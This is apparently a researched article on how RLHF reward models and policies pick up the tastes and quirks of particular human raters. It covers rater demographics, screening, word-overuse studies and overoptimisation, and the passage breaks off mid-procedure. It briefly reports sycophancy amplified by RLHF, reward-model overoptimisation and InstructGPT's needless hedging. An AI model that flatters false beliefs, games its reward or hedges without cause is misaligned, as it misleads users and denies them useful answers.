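# Rotating and diversifying human raters to keep a trained model from fitting their quirks

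## How does a policy come to depend on who its raters are?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. Raters, usually paid contractors, compare two or more outputs for the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A developer then adjusts the model to produce more of what the raters liked. The method suits qualities that most people recognise but nobody can write down as a rule, such as tact or clarity. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, developers can train against the checker instead of using raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, treats such checkers as a complement to human judgment because they capture only a narrow part of what makes an answer good.

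Raters' preferences reflect taste, such as a liking for bullet points or a distrust of them, as well as considered judgment. A preference label combines both in a single bit, so a trained model can pick up habits that depend on whom the developer happened to hire. People have proposed three remedies: replacing the raters as training goes on, recruiting a more varied set, or modeling each rater separately. To judge these remedies, it helps to know where in training a rater's taste enters and why it persists.

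### From comparisons to a policy

Much later work follows the recipe of InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and started from GPT-3, a model that predicts text. The contractors wrote sample answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt. Ranking nine outputs yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so a few people can produce a lot of data. To save money, the researchers had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each.

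The researchers then fitted a reward model, which is a language model with its last layer swapped for one that gives a single number, the score, for any prompt and output. The comparisons contain no scores, only winners and losers. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952, bridges the gap. It makes the chance that a rater prefers one output depend on the difference between the two scores:

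$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters to make this loss as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the output the rater preferred, and $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected. $D$ is the set of all comparisons, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The score is $r_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the reward model's adjustable parameters. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a score difference into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred output scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13; if it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore moves the scores most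 where they conflict most with the raters' choices. Adding the same constant to every score does not change the loss, because the loss depends only on score differences.

In the last step the developer trains the language model itself, which at this stage goes by the name of policy, to produce outputs with high scores. A penalty discourages it from drifting away from its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

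Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its starting point, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the output probabilities have moved between the two. The coefficient $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty on that movement. In theory, this problem has an exact solution, in which the new probability of each output is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\tau}$. Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, using direct preference optimisation. As Liu and colleagues show, this method rests on the same Bradley–Terry model, with the score implicit in the policy's own probabilities, so it depends on the raters in the same way.

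None of these formulas includes a variable for the rater, so they treat every rating as if the same preference mechanism had produced it.

### Five parts of a judgment

Suppose rater $i$, who belongs to group $g$, forms an overall liking $u_i$ for an output. It helps to write that liking as a sum:

$$u_i = \text{quality} + \text{shared surface preference} + \text{group skew}_g + \text{rater quirk}_i + \text{random error}$$

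- Quality is what the developer asked the rater to judge, for instance whether the answer is correct and useful.
- A shared surface preference is a liking for some outward feature that raters of most groups have in common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists two among the usual faults of preference data: longer answers look more helpful, and raters prefer fluent answers that are wrong.
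- Group skew is a stable preference that one group of raters holds and others do not, such as a regional norm about how blunt a reply should be.
- A rater quirk is one person's stable preference with no bearing on the quality in question.
- Random error is the rest: misreadings, slips, fatigue at the end of a shift. It has no steady direction.

The split is conceptual, and datasets don't come with the parts labelled, but research on measurement makes similar distinctions. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) separates the answers a rater would stably endorse from the errors the rater makes in recording them. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) measured a split of this kind on a benchmark where language models turn sentences into emojis and a panel of three rates the results. Among the random factors, annotator identity accounted for 29.1% of the variance and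 residual noise for 32.6%. The choice of language model, which the benchmark is meant to measure, accounted for 0.7% of the total. Dropping one annotator changed the winning model in two cases out of three. Part of the annotator effect is harmless for RLHF, since someone who rates everything generously adds the same amount to both outputs in a pair and the amount cancels, but a liking for a feature that only one of the outputs has does not cancel.

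### Why errors fade and quirks stay

If raters mark the wrong output at random in 30% of comparisons, a pair they would otherwise split 80 to 20 appears in the data as 62 to 38. The score gap shrinks, but the better output still comes out ahead as long as the error rate stays below half. Experiments support this. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets, and their reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 without crossing it. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer method. With a quarter of the labels corrupted at random, its reward model scored 0.804 on the test suite RewardBench, which was competitive with the version trained on clean labels.

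More labels from the same rater reduce the effect of her random mistakes but not of her quirks. Her mistakes fall on both sides of any given feature, so their effect on the fitted score shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. A quirk pushes the score the same way every time, so more comparisons from her only measure it more precisely. The loss function rewards fitting a stable quirk just as it rewards fitting quality, because both are regularities in her choices, and a score that reflects them predicts those choices better. Adding other raters does dilute the quirk, though the policy can undo much of the dilution.

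### One rater who likes summaries

Suppose ten raters share the work equally, with one rater per comparison. One always favours an answer that ends with a summary, and the other nine do not care about summaries. When two answers are equally good and only one has a summary, the nine split evenly and the tenth always picks the one with the summary. In the pooled data, the answer with the summary wins 55% of such pairs.

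A reward model that fits this exactly gives the summary a score advantage of $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20. That is a small bonus, and nobody inspecting the reward model would worry much about it. But the policy's training multiplies the odds of an output with a summary by $e^{0.20/\tau}$. If the starting model closed 20% of its answers with a summary and $\tau$ is 0.1, the share rises to about 65%. At $\tau = 0.05$ it reaches 93%. A taste that one rater in ten holds, and that moved the vote by five points, now shows up in more than nine answers out of ten. (This assumes that the two kinds of answer are otherwise equal in score and that training reaches its theoretical optimum, which real training only approaches.)

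The habit also spreads to prompts the tenth rater never saw. The simplest reward model, which Liu and colleagues write as a weighted sum of features, has one weight for "ends with a summary". That weight applies to a poem or a one-line answer as much as to the long explanations she judged. A large network could limit the bonus to long explanations, but only if the data contain comparisons that show the difference.

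Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same algebra to a different cause, raters whose judgment shifts under stress. They offer a hypothesis with illustrative numbers and say that nobody has measured the size of the effect in a real system. The amplifying step has firmer support. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that optimisation makes a trait more common exactly when the trait correlates positively with the exponentially weighted reward among the starting model's outputs. The trait they study is agreement with a user's false belief. The size of the shift also depends on how mixed the starting behaviour is. For example, training can't amplify a preference for summaries if the starting model never writes them.

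InstructGPT's hedging may be a similar case to the summary habit. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, then listed the possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their instructions caused this by telling raters to reward humility about what one knows. Raters may then have rewarded hedging, and the reward model may have learned that preference. They did not test this explanation. If they are right, the preference came from instructions given to every rater, so swapping one rater for another under the same instructions would hardly have helped.

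### Overoptimisation

The summary habit is an example of overoptimisation, in which training keeps raising the reward model's score while the quality behind it stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices and optimised policies against those smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and $\beta$ governs how fast further drift reduces the gain.

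More data lets a policy drift further before it stops improving, but this limit rises slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with newer models and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the drift allowed. Drift much beyond $\log M$ brings no further gain and risks harm. A hundredfold increase in comparisons, from ten thousand to a million, would justify only about 50% more drift.

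These results are less reassuring about quirks, though, because both studies use one fixed model in place of all human raters and treat its judgments as the truth, quirks included. More comparisons help the small model copy the large one more accurately, but a more accurate copy also reproduces any quirks in the source of the labels.

A stronger penalty doesn't fully solve the problem either. At $\tau = 1$, the share of answers with summaries in the example would rise only from 20% to 23%, but the same penalty would also hold back every improvement the raters were right about. Gao and colleagues found something similar in their setup, where the penalty affected the gold score like stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

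### Three changes to the pool

Rotation targets rater quirks by replacing some or all raters between rounds of training. Broadening targets group skew by recruiting raters from more demographic groups, countries or languages. Rater modelling targets both by predicting each rater's judgments separately, instead of one pooled judgment, to separate quirks and skew from what the raters have in common.

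Rotating raters requires collecting comparisons in rounds. The InstructGPT recipe allows this, since a developer can collect new comparisons on the latest policy and fit a new reward model, but most of its comparisons came from the earlier, imitation-trained models. Modelling raters requires more than a reliability score for each person. A common method scores each rater by how closely their choices follow one shared ranking. This measures how often a rater makes mistakes, but it can't represent the rater who likes summaries, who is perfectly consistent but ranks the outputs differently.

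Random error requires none of the three, since collecting more comparisons averages it out. Surface preferences that nearly all raters share are harder to detect, because comparing raters with one another reveals only how they differ.

### A wrong target or a choice of target

Quirks can usually be treated as contamination. The developer wanted useful answers, and the summary has nothing to do with usefulness, so a policy that adds one everywhere has learned the wrong behavior, unless it is meant to be a private assistant for the tenth rater alone. Group skew is harder to classify, because what one developer calls skew another may call the values of people the model is supposed to serve.

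*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case any departure from what the designers would have chosen is a mistake. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold some authority over how the system behaves, as a representative sample of the public. A group's distinctive view of what counts as offensive is noise in the first role. In the second, it is the evidence about that community that raters are there to supply, and in the third, it has a claim to be counted. The third role gives no reason to count one rater's love of summaries, since on Coyne's account a lone annotator has no such authority.

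Ouyang and colleagues wrote that aligning to the average rater may be undesirable where raters disagree, and that for text that disproportionately affects a minority group, one might want to give more weight to raters from that group. Doing so would deliberately increase the influence of a group preference. The comparisons would look the same whether the developer regards that preference as skew or as a legitimate claim, so researchers who report less group skew have to state whose preferences they took as the target.

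## Who rates the outputs of language models?

Developers need to know whose preferences are already in the data before deciding whose to count. Several laboratories surveyed their raters between 2020 and 2022. The surveys are small, but they show how much a pool of raters can change from one project to the next, even within one company.

### Four surveys

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained an OpenAI model to summarise Reddit posts. They found raters through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and two labelling companies, Scale AI and Lionbridge. The 21 raters who answered a voluntary survey came from seven countries, though White and American raters were the largest groups. Two years later, OpenAI found contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a survey by Ouyang and colleagues, more were Filipino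 or Bangladeshi than American.

Anthropic and Google used raters only in the United States. Ganguli and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 people to provoke Anthropic's models into harmful replies and to choose the more harmful of two replies. Most came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Thoppilan and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, had 116 workers from a vendor judge whether a Google dialogue model's replies were safe.

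| Survey | Respondents | Nationality or residence | White | With a degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 21 | 45% American, 30% Filipino | 43% | 86% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 19 of about 40 | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | 32% | 89% |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 115 of 324 | All US-based | 82% | 64% |
| Thoppilan and colleagues | 116 | All US-based | 41% | 77% |

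The percentages in the InstructGPT survey are less precise than they look, since 22% is four people. Three respondents were American, and about 22 of the 40 contractors either skipped the survey or left out their nationality, so the American share of all contractors could be anywhere from 8% to over 60%. The categories are also rough. The questionnaire had no South Asian option, so the Bangladeshi raters presumably ticked "Southeast Asian", which 53% of respondents chose. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, more than a third had a master's degree, and none had a doctorate.

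A high level of education is the one trait all four pools share. Ganguli and colleagues cite a census figure of 33% for Americans with a college degree, while every pool in the table is at 64% or higher (Google's figure includes two-year associate degrees). OpenAI's two pools were international, and they had the highest shares of graduates. Anthropic's respondents were only slightly whiter than the US population, but just one of the 115 identified as Hispanic and none was under 25. Google tried to recruit a representative set of raters, and 27% of its safety raters were Black, but Thoppilan and colleagues warn that their raters may still not fully reflect the people who use the product.

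### A few people do most of the rating

Surveys count each rater once, but a few raters can produce most of the comparisons a reward model learns from. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of the data for an early Anthropic assistant, or about 4% each on average. In the earlier example, the rater who likes summaries supplied 10%, so three of these workers with her taste would together have had slightly more influence than she did.

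The concentration of work among a few people was partly deliberate. Bai and colleagues looked for the most prolific workers, assessed them, and kept working with the ones they liked until the project ended. In the red-teaming work by Ganguli and colleagues, about 50 of some 300 workers made 80% of the attacks. Those 50 made about twenty times as many attacks per person as the others.

All four surveys were anonymous or stripped of identifying details, so nobody can match the answers to the ratings or tell whether the busiest raters resembled the people surveyed. For example, the 94 White respondents in Anthropic's survey may have produced nearly all of the comparisons or a small part of them.

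### What screening removes

Developers usually narrow the pool of raters several times before anyone rates an output, often starting with country. Bai and colleagues tried Mechanical Turk workers from outside the United States and found the data considerably worse, though they relied on spot-checks and say that they did no systematic study. *STAR*, a red-teaming project, used only US residents "for logistical reasons", according to its 2024 paper. Language also limits the pool, though less visibly. Over 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, so its raters needed good English whatever their nationality, and four Bangladeshi freelancers who can judge English text for an American company don't represent Bangladesh well.

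Researchers also test individual raters. Bai and colleagues assessed theirs by their writing, conjecturing that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its replies better. This favours articulate people and may favour those whose taste in prose is close to the researchers' own. Even so, when the researchers later rated a sample themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, where coin flips would give 50%.

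OpenAI selected raters directly for agreement with its researchers because, in an earlier summarisation project, the two groups had judged quality differently. The resulting model wrote summaries that the raters liked but the researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore kept only raters who passed a threshold for speed and agreement with the researchers, gave them regular feedback, and fired the lowest performers. On one subset of the data, their raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues set a soft cutoff of 75% agreement, both on ranking outputs and on flagging sensitive text. They also graded candidates' written replies to delicate prompts.

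A cutoff like this penalizes disagreement with the researchers as if it were carelessness. Suppose two candidates each make careless mistakes on 15% of pairs, and the researchers' choices serve as the answer key. The candidate who shares the researchers' views scores 85%. The other belongs to a group that disagrees with the researchers on a fifth of the pairs. She matches the key on 85% of the pairs where her group agrees with the researchers, and on 15% of the rest, where she matches it only by mistake. She scores 71% overall and fails. A third candidate, who shares the researchers' views but makes careless mistakes on 24% of pairs, scores 76% and passes, although he is less careful than she is.

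The same test would miss the rater who likes summaries. Her taste decides only pairs that are otherwise equal, and if the researchers don't care about summaries, they choose at random on those pairs. She agrees with them half the time, as any other rater would. So a test of agreement can remove much of a group's skew, along with any legitimate differences the group has, and still leave a rater's quirk in place.

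It is unclear how much screening makes a pool of raters more uniform in practice. The InstructGPT survey covers the people OpenAI hired and not the candidates it turned down, so it can't show whether the screening test changed the mix. Ouyang and colleagues also hired raters from the same vendors without the test, to check the finished model against people who had not helped train it. Those raters agreed with one another 77% of the time, against 73% for the screened ones, the reverse of what one would expect if screening had made the pool much more uniform. It is also not obvious that stricter selection improves the data. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the workers with poorer agreement, their reward model did not get more accurate, though those workers had already passed the initial threshold.

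Selecting raters for agreement with the designers makes sense if the raters are there to extend the designers' judgment, in Coyne's terms, but much less sense if they are supposed to represent the public. The raters hired by Stiennon and colleagues are of the first kind. The researchers say openly that they define a good summary by their own judgment and hire people because they can't do all the comparisons themselves.

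OpenAI made one attempt to select raters for breadth. Ouyang and colleagues write that, for legal reasons, they could not hire contractors by demographic criteria. Instead, they asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for, and used the answers to build a team that covered many areas. But candidates could feel comfortable doing this for a group they didn't belong to, and one person could claim a dozen groups.

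### The workforce of 2025 and 2026

Developers have since moved towards paid specialists, though they still use general raters. CBS News reports in *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* that AI companies are looking for doctors, litigators, air traffic controllers and improv actors, among others. Mercor, which recruits such specialists, told CBS that its AI training jobs pay $105 an hour on average. One of its listings offered up to $350 for expertise in psychiatry, and general reviewers could earn $50.

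The broadest count comes from Deel, a payroll and hiring company, which found more than 70,000 people training AI systems for over 600 organisations, according to ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%*. Deel places 58% of these workers in the United States, 7.2% in India, 4.6% in the Philippines and 1.7% in Kenya. ITPro presents the American figure as a share of the world's total, but the data are Deel's own and presumably leave out workers whom developers pay through other companies. The count also covers everything from basic annotation to expert feedback, so it is not limited to people who rate outputs.

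Deel's pay figures are a useful check on Mercor's. Only 6% of the trainers earned more than $100 an hour, while 30% earned between $15 and $20. In the United States, the median man earned $50 and the median woman $30. If men earn more because they hold more of the specialist jobs, the mix of men and women judging medical or legal answers differs from the mix judging everything else. Women could also be getting less for the same work, and we can't tell which from the medians alone.

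*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, covers the low end of the market, drawing on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. The workers' median wage was $15 an hour, and two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks. Some 87% said they regularly received tasks they were not adequately trained to do. More than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short for accurate work. AWU-CWA is part of the Communications Workers of America, a union with an interest in organising these workers, and the report argues for their right to bargain. The sample is also small compared with the roughly 40,000 American trainers that Deel's figures imply. Still, if the complaint about time is widespread, it matters for the ratings, because a rater with no time to check an answer has to judge it mostly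 by how it looks.

The news site bianet reported in 2026 that applicants to the recruiting platforms now have a video interview with an AI avatar, which assesses the content of their answers but also their cadence, enunciation and pacing, supposedly as signs of logical thinking. Cadence has no obvious connection with the ability to judge a legal argument, and it varies with a speaker's accent and first language. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. A platform that recruits in fifty countries could lose much of the variety among its applicants at this step. No one has published a comparison of accepted and rejected applicants that would show whether this happens.

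A psychiatrist will catch errors in an answer about medication that a general rater would miss, and that probably matters a lot. But relying on specialists can also make each rater's quirks harder to dilute, because only a few people may be qualified to rate a given subject. If five psychiatrists rate all the answers about mental health, each has a fifth of the influence on that subject, even if thousands of people rate other subjects.

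The evidence on turnover is mostly anecdotal. One freelancer told bianet that the workforce on her project tripled while she was there. Her work fell from twenty hours a week to three hours in total over her last two weeks, and she left after a little more than two months. Another had spent two years on a team of 30 when an email announced, without warning, that the project was over. Neither account gives an industry-wide rate, but in both, the pool of raters changed because of cost and scheduling rather than planned rotation. Pools were already changing on a smaller scale in 2022, when Bai and colleagues noted that their set of crowdworkers had changed during the project.

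### What developers disclose

The InstructGPT paper discloses a lot about its raters by later standards. It names the vendors, gives the screening criteria with their cutoffs, and prints the survey results and parts of the instructions. *STAR* reports its participants' ethnicity, gender, age, religion and disability status, along with the 1,622 hours they spent on annotation. Some papers report less. In a checklist at the end of *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), the researchers state that they did not collect their raters' demographics. Instead, they cite a 2018 study of Mechanical Turk as a whole, which put 75% of its workers in the United States and 16% in India. Those figures were seven years old and reveal very little about the people who took this particular job.

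Papers also still cite old figures. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Anthropic's raters, in the present tense, as largely White crowdworkers, and repeats the 63% agreement rate from 2022. Both may be long out of date because the labour market has changed. PRISM and Community Alignment, two public datasets of preferences, include participants deliberately recruited from several countries, but those participants don't show who rates for commercial products.

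The raters themselves can't easily supply the missing information. CBS News found that job postings usually don't name the AI developer and that workers must sign non-disclosure agreements. The freelancer who described her two months to bianet asked it to withhold her name because of confidentiality clauses in her contract.

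## Do trained models pick up the habits of particular raters?

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) asked whether language models learn the habits of the people who produce their training data as well as the task. They used BERT, a small language model from 2018, and three datasets written by crowdworkers. OpenBookQA has about 5,500 multiple-choice science questions by 84 writers, and CommonsenseQA has about 11,100 everyday-knowledge questions by 132. MNLI has about 400,000 sentence pairs by 380 writers. For each pair, the writer read one sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither.

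Giving BERT the ID of each example's writer raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, and from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, though the CommonsenseQA gain could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The ID contains no knowledge of the subject, so it can only help if the writer has habits that give away the answer, such as making the correct option the longest.

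BERT could also identify prolific writers from the text alone. Geva and colleagues measured this with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the model misses a writer's examples or attributes other people's examples to that writer. BERT's F1 was between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five busiest CommonsenseQA writers. It was 0.8 for the busiest OpenBookQA writer, who had produced 24% of the dataset, and below 0.5 for each of the busiest MNLI writers.

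The researchers then removed five occasional writers from BERT's training data, tested it on those writers' questions, and compared its accuracy with that on a random split of the same size. On OpenBookQA, they did this with five different sets of writers, and accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points in all five tests, which is hard to dismiss. The 23-point drop is uncertain, though, because that test set had only about 44 questions and the result varied by nearly eight points between runs. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell in only about half the cases.

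A drop like this could also mean that the new writers' questions were just harder. To check, Geva and colleagues held out one prolific writer at a time, then moved 10%, 20% or 30% of that writer's questions into the training set, removing other questions to keep its size constant. If the questions were just harder, training on a few of them should barely help with the rest. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the top five writers, so the drop came from BERT's unfamiliarity with the writer.

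The same procedure made almost no difference on MNLI. Geva and colleagues suggest that MNLI's size and its more even division of work made the model less sensitive to any one annotator. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by shrinking the dataset or dividing the work less evenly. If they are right, Anthropic's early assistant may have been sensitive to individual raters, since about 20 people supplied 80% of its comparisons.

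### Choosing leaves less of a trace than writing

Geva's crowdworkers wrote their own questions, whereas a preference rater only chooses between two outputs that a model has already written. The rater therefore can't be identified from the text unless she handles particular topics, so an ordinary reward model can't favour summaries only when the rater who likes them is judging. It learns just the small, general bonus described earlier. The drop on new raters should be much smaller than the drops on OpenBookQA.

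InstructGPT's contractors did both jobs, however, and for the stage that trained GPT-3 on their sample answers, the 2019 results apply more directly.

In one of two 2022 tests of the rating stage, Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four, and measured how well the models predicted the choices of the fifth. They repeated this until each group had been left out. Accuracy was 72.4% (±0.4) on raters in the training set and 69.6% (±0.9) on left-out raters. Guessing would score 50%, so the 2.8-point drop is about an eighth of the models' advantage over guessing.

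In the second test, Ouyang and colleagues used their unscreened raters, who had contributed no training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did. The researchers concluded that their models weren't simply overfitting to the training raters, and called for more work on broader groups of users.

That conclusion is fair but limited, because the held-out raters were not very different from the training raters. In the first test, they were colleagues who had passed the same screening for agreement with the researchers. In the second, they came from the same vendors. If both groups like confident prose, or both follow an instruction to reward hedging, a reward model that has learned this preference will predict both groups equally well and show no gap.

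The first test could also miss a quirk that only one rater has. In the earlier example, one rater in a pool of ten always picks the answer with a summary. When two answers are equal in quality and differ only in having a summary, a reward model that favours summaries will correctly predict the training pool's choices 55% of the time, and those of new raters who don't care about summaries 50% of the time. If such pairs make up a tenth of the data, the quirk adds half a point to the overall gap. That is smaller than the margin of error in the InstructGPT test, but in the earlier calculation the same quirk was enough to put summaries in most of the policy's answers.

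Asking new raters whether they like the finished policy is not a much more sensitive test of whether it picked up the original raters' habits. People who don't mind summaries will still choose InstructGPT over GPT-3 because it does what they asked. The largest InstructGPT model won 85% of its comparisons with GPT-3, and a difference that big would outweigh most matters of taste.

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared crowdworkers with screened experts using MultiPref, a dataset in which two of each judged every pair of outputs. On the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the two pools picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Both pools still ranked the six models in the same order, so the ranking did not reveal this disagreement. Jha estimates that with ten models, switching pools would change at least one model's rank with probability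 0.86. Jha suspects that a reward model would inherit the disagreement, because it learns from the individual pairs, but did not train one to test this.

### The case of "delve"

The best-known habit that people trace to raters is the overuse of certain words. The words ChatGPT overuses are now common enough in print that researchers use them to estimate how much text comes from language models. One such analysis, which *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites, implies that authors used a language model on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024.

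In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 such words by comparing abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, with abstracts that ChatGPT-3.5 wrote on the same topics. In the PubMed abstracts, "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. The most likely training sources don't seem to explain why ChatGPT uses the word so often. ChatGPT used "delves" 183 times per million words, compared with about three in physics and mathematics preprints and fewer than one in news text and Wikipedia.

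To see whether later training was responsible, they compared the base version of Meta's Llama 2 with the chat version, which had also gone through fine-tuning and RLHF. Human-written and ChatGPT-written abstracts were about equally predictable to the base version, but ChatGPT's were clearly more predictable to the chat version. Something in the later training had moved Llama towards ChatGPT's style, but this comparison can't separate the effect of human ratings from that of the rest of the fine-tuning, or show whether the difference came from the 21 words or other features of the style.

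So Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India to stand in for the raters and showed them pairs of abstracts about the same study, one with several of the words, such as "delve" and "surpasses", and one with none. After exclusions, they had only 607 usable ratings of such pairs. Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.17). When the version with the words had "delve" in its first sentence, preference for it was about eight points below an even split. In the other pairs, participants favored the version with the words by less than two points, which is well within chance. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with chatbots. They also blame their materials, since forcing a word like "surpasses" into an abstract that doesn't need it makes the abstract worse.

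Juzek and Ward (2025) fixed several of these problems in a larger study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They had the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 continue nearly 10,000 half-abstracts and looked for words that the tuned version used more. "Underscore" went from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million. "Nuanced" showed the largest rise, about 84-fold, though from a base of roughly one occurrence in the whole sample. The researchers then had the tuned model write hundreds of versions of each abstract, so that without forcing any words in, they could pair the version that used these words most with one of similar length that used them least.

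This time they recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa. They discarded nearly half, mostly for failing attention checks or rating implausibly fast, and kept 4,039 ratings of 30 pairs. Participants chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

That is a small effect, and the evidence for it is weaker than the reported p-value of below 0.01 suggests. The test treats every rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair drew about 135 ratings. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that accounts for these repeated ratings, and report a test statistic of 33.2. But that statistic compares the share with zero, when the question is whether it exceeds 50%. Their figures imply that 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, and chance alone would produce a departure that large about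 one time in eight.

Even if the preference is real, it may be too weak to explain Llama's increased use of these words by itself. By the formula for the trained policy given earlier, a 52.4% preference multiplies the odds of a rare word by about 2.6 when $\tau$ is 0.1 and by 6.8 when $\tau$ is 0.05. "Underscore" rose 29-fold, which would need a $\tau$ of about 0.03. This calculation probably overstates the effect, because participants were reacting to several words at once and each word presumably accounted for only part of the preference. Either real raters like these words more than the participants did, or something else in Llama's training contributed. Real raters might well have a stronger preference, since Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters treat certain words as a sign of quality, and the participants they excluded for answering too quickly might have done this most.

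The results for "nuanced" also fit the theory poorly. Participants chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. They may have learned to distrust the word by 2025, as the Indian participants apparently had with "delve", but Juzek and Ward noticed this pattern after the fact and say it needs more data.

### Does African English explain it?

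A popular explanation for why ChatGPT says "delve" is that AI companies hired raters in Africa, and the word is common in Nigerian English. The explanation is appealing because it traces a strange habit to the word preferences of one group of raters. For it to be true, African raters must have done much of the relevant work, they must use words like "delve" more than other English speakers do, and this must have led them to favour outputs containing those words.

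Little is known about the first point. The largest groups in the small InstructGPT survey were not African, but later projects may have hired differently. On the second point, Juzek and Ward checked the International Corpus of English, which collects texts from many countries, and found no sign that the 21 words are especially common in any variety. But the corpus is too small to settle the question, with about a million words for most varieties. That is enough to detect a country whose writers used "delves" as often as ChatGPT did, 183 times per million words, but hardly enough to distinguish a country with three uses from a country with one.

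We can learn little about the third point from either experiment. The 2024 study had only Indian participants, who disliked "delve". The 2025 study had mostly African participants, but Juzek and Ward had removed every version containing any of the first study's 21 words, including "delve", because of the backlash against those words. Neither study had an American or British comparison group, so we can't tell whether African raters like such words more than other raters do. The story could still be true, but these studies give no good reason to believe it.

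Juzek and Ward leave open whether the preference comes from who the raters are or from the task they do. It may come from their age, since raters tend to be young and almost all the overused words were already spreading before chatbots, or from skimming unfamiliar text for pay. Recruiting raters from other places might correct a taste that comes from dialect, but new raters under the same time pressure would probably skim just as much. An experiment could separate the two explanations by recruiting raters in, say, Nigeria and Britain, and giving half of each group too little time to read.

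### How to test for it

The rater-disjoint test measures how much a reward model loses when it has to predict people who contributed nothing to its training. Its result is the transfer gap:

$$G = A_{\text{training raters}} - A_{\text{held-out raters}}$$

Here $A$ is the share of choices the model predicts correctly, and both shares come from prompts that the model has not trained on. Assembled from the studies that have run parts of it, the procedure goes like this:

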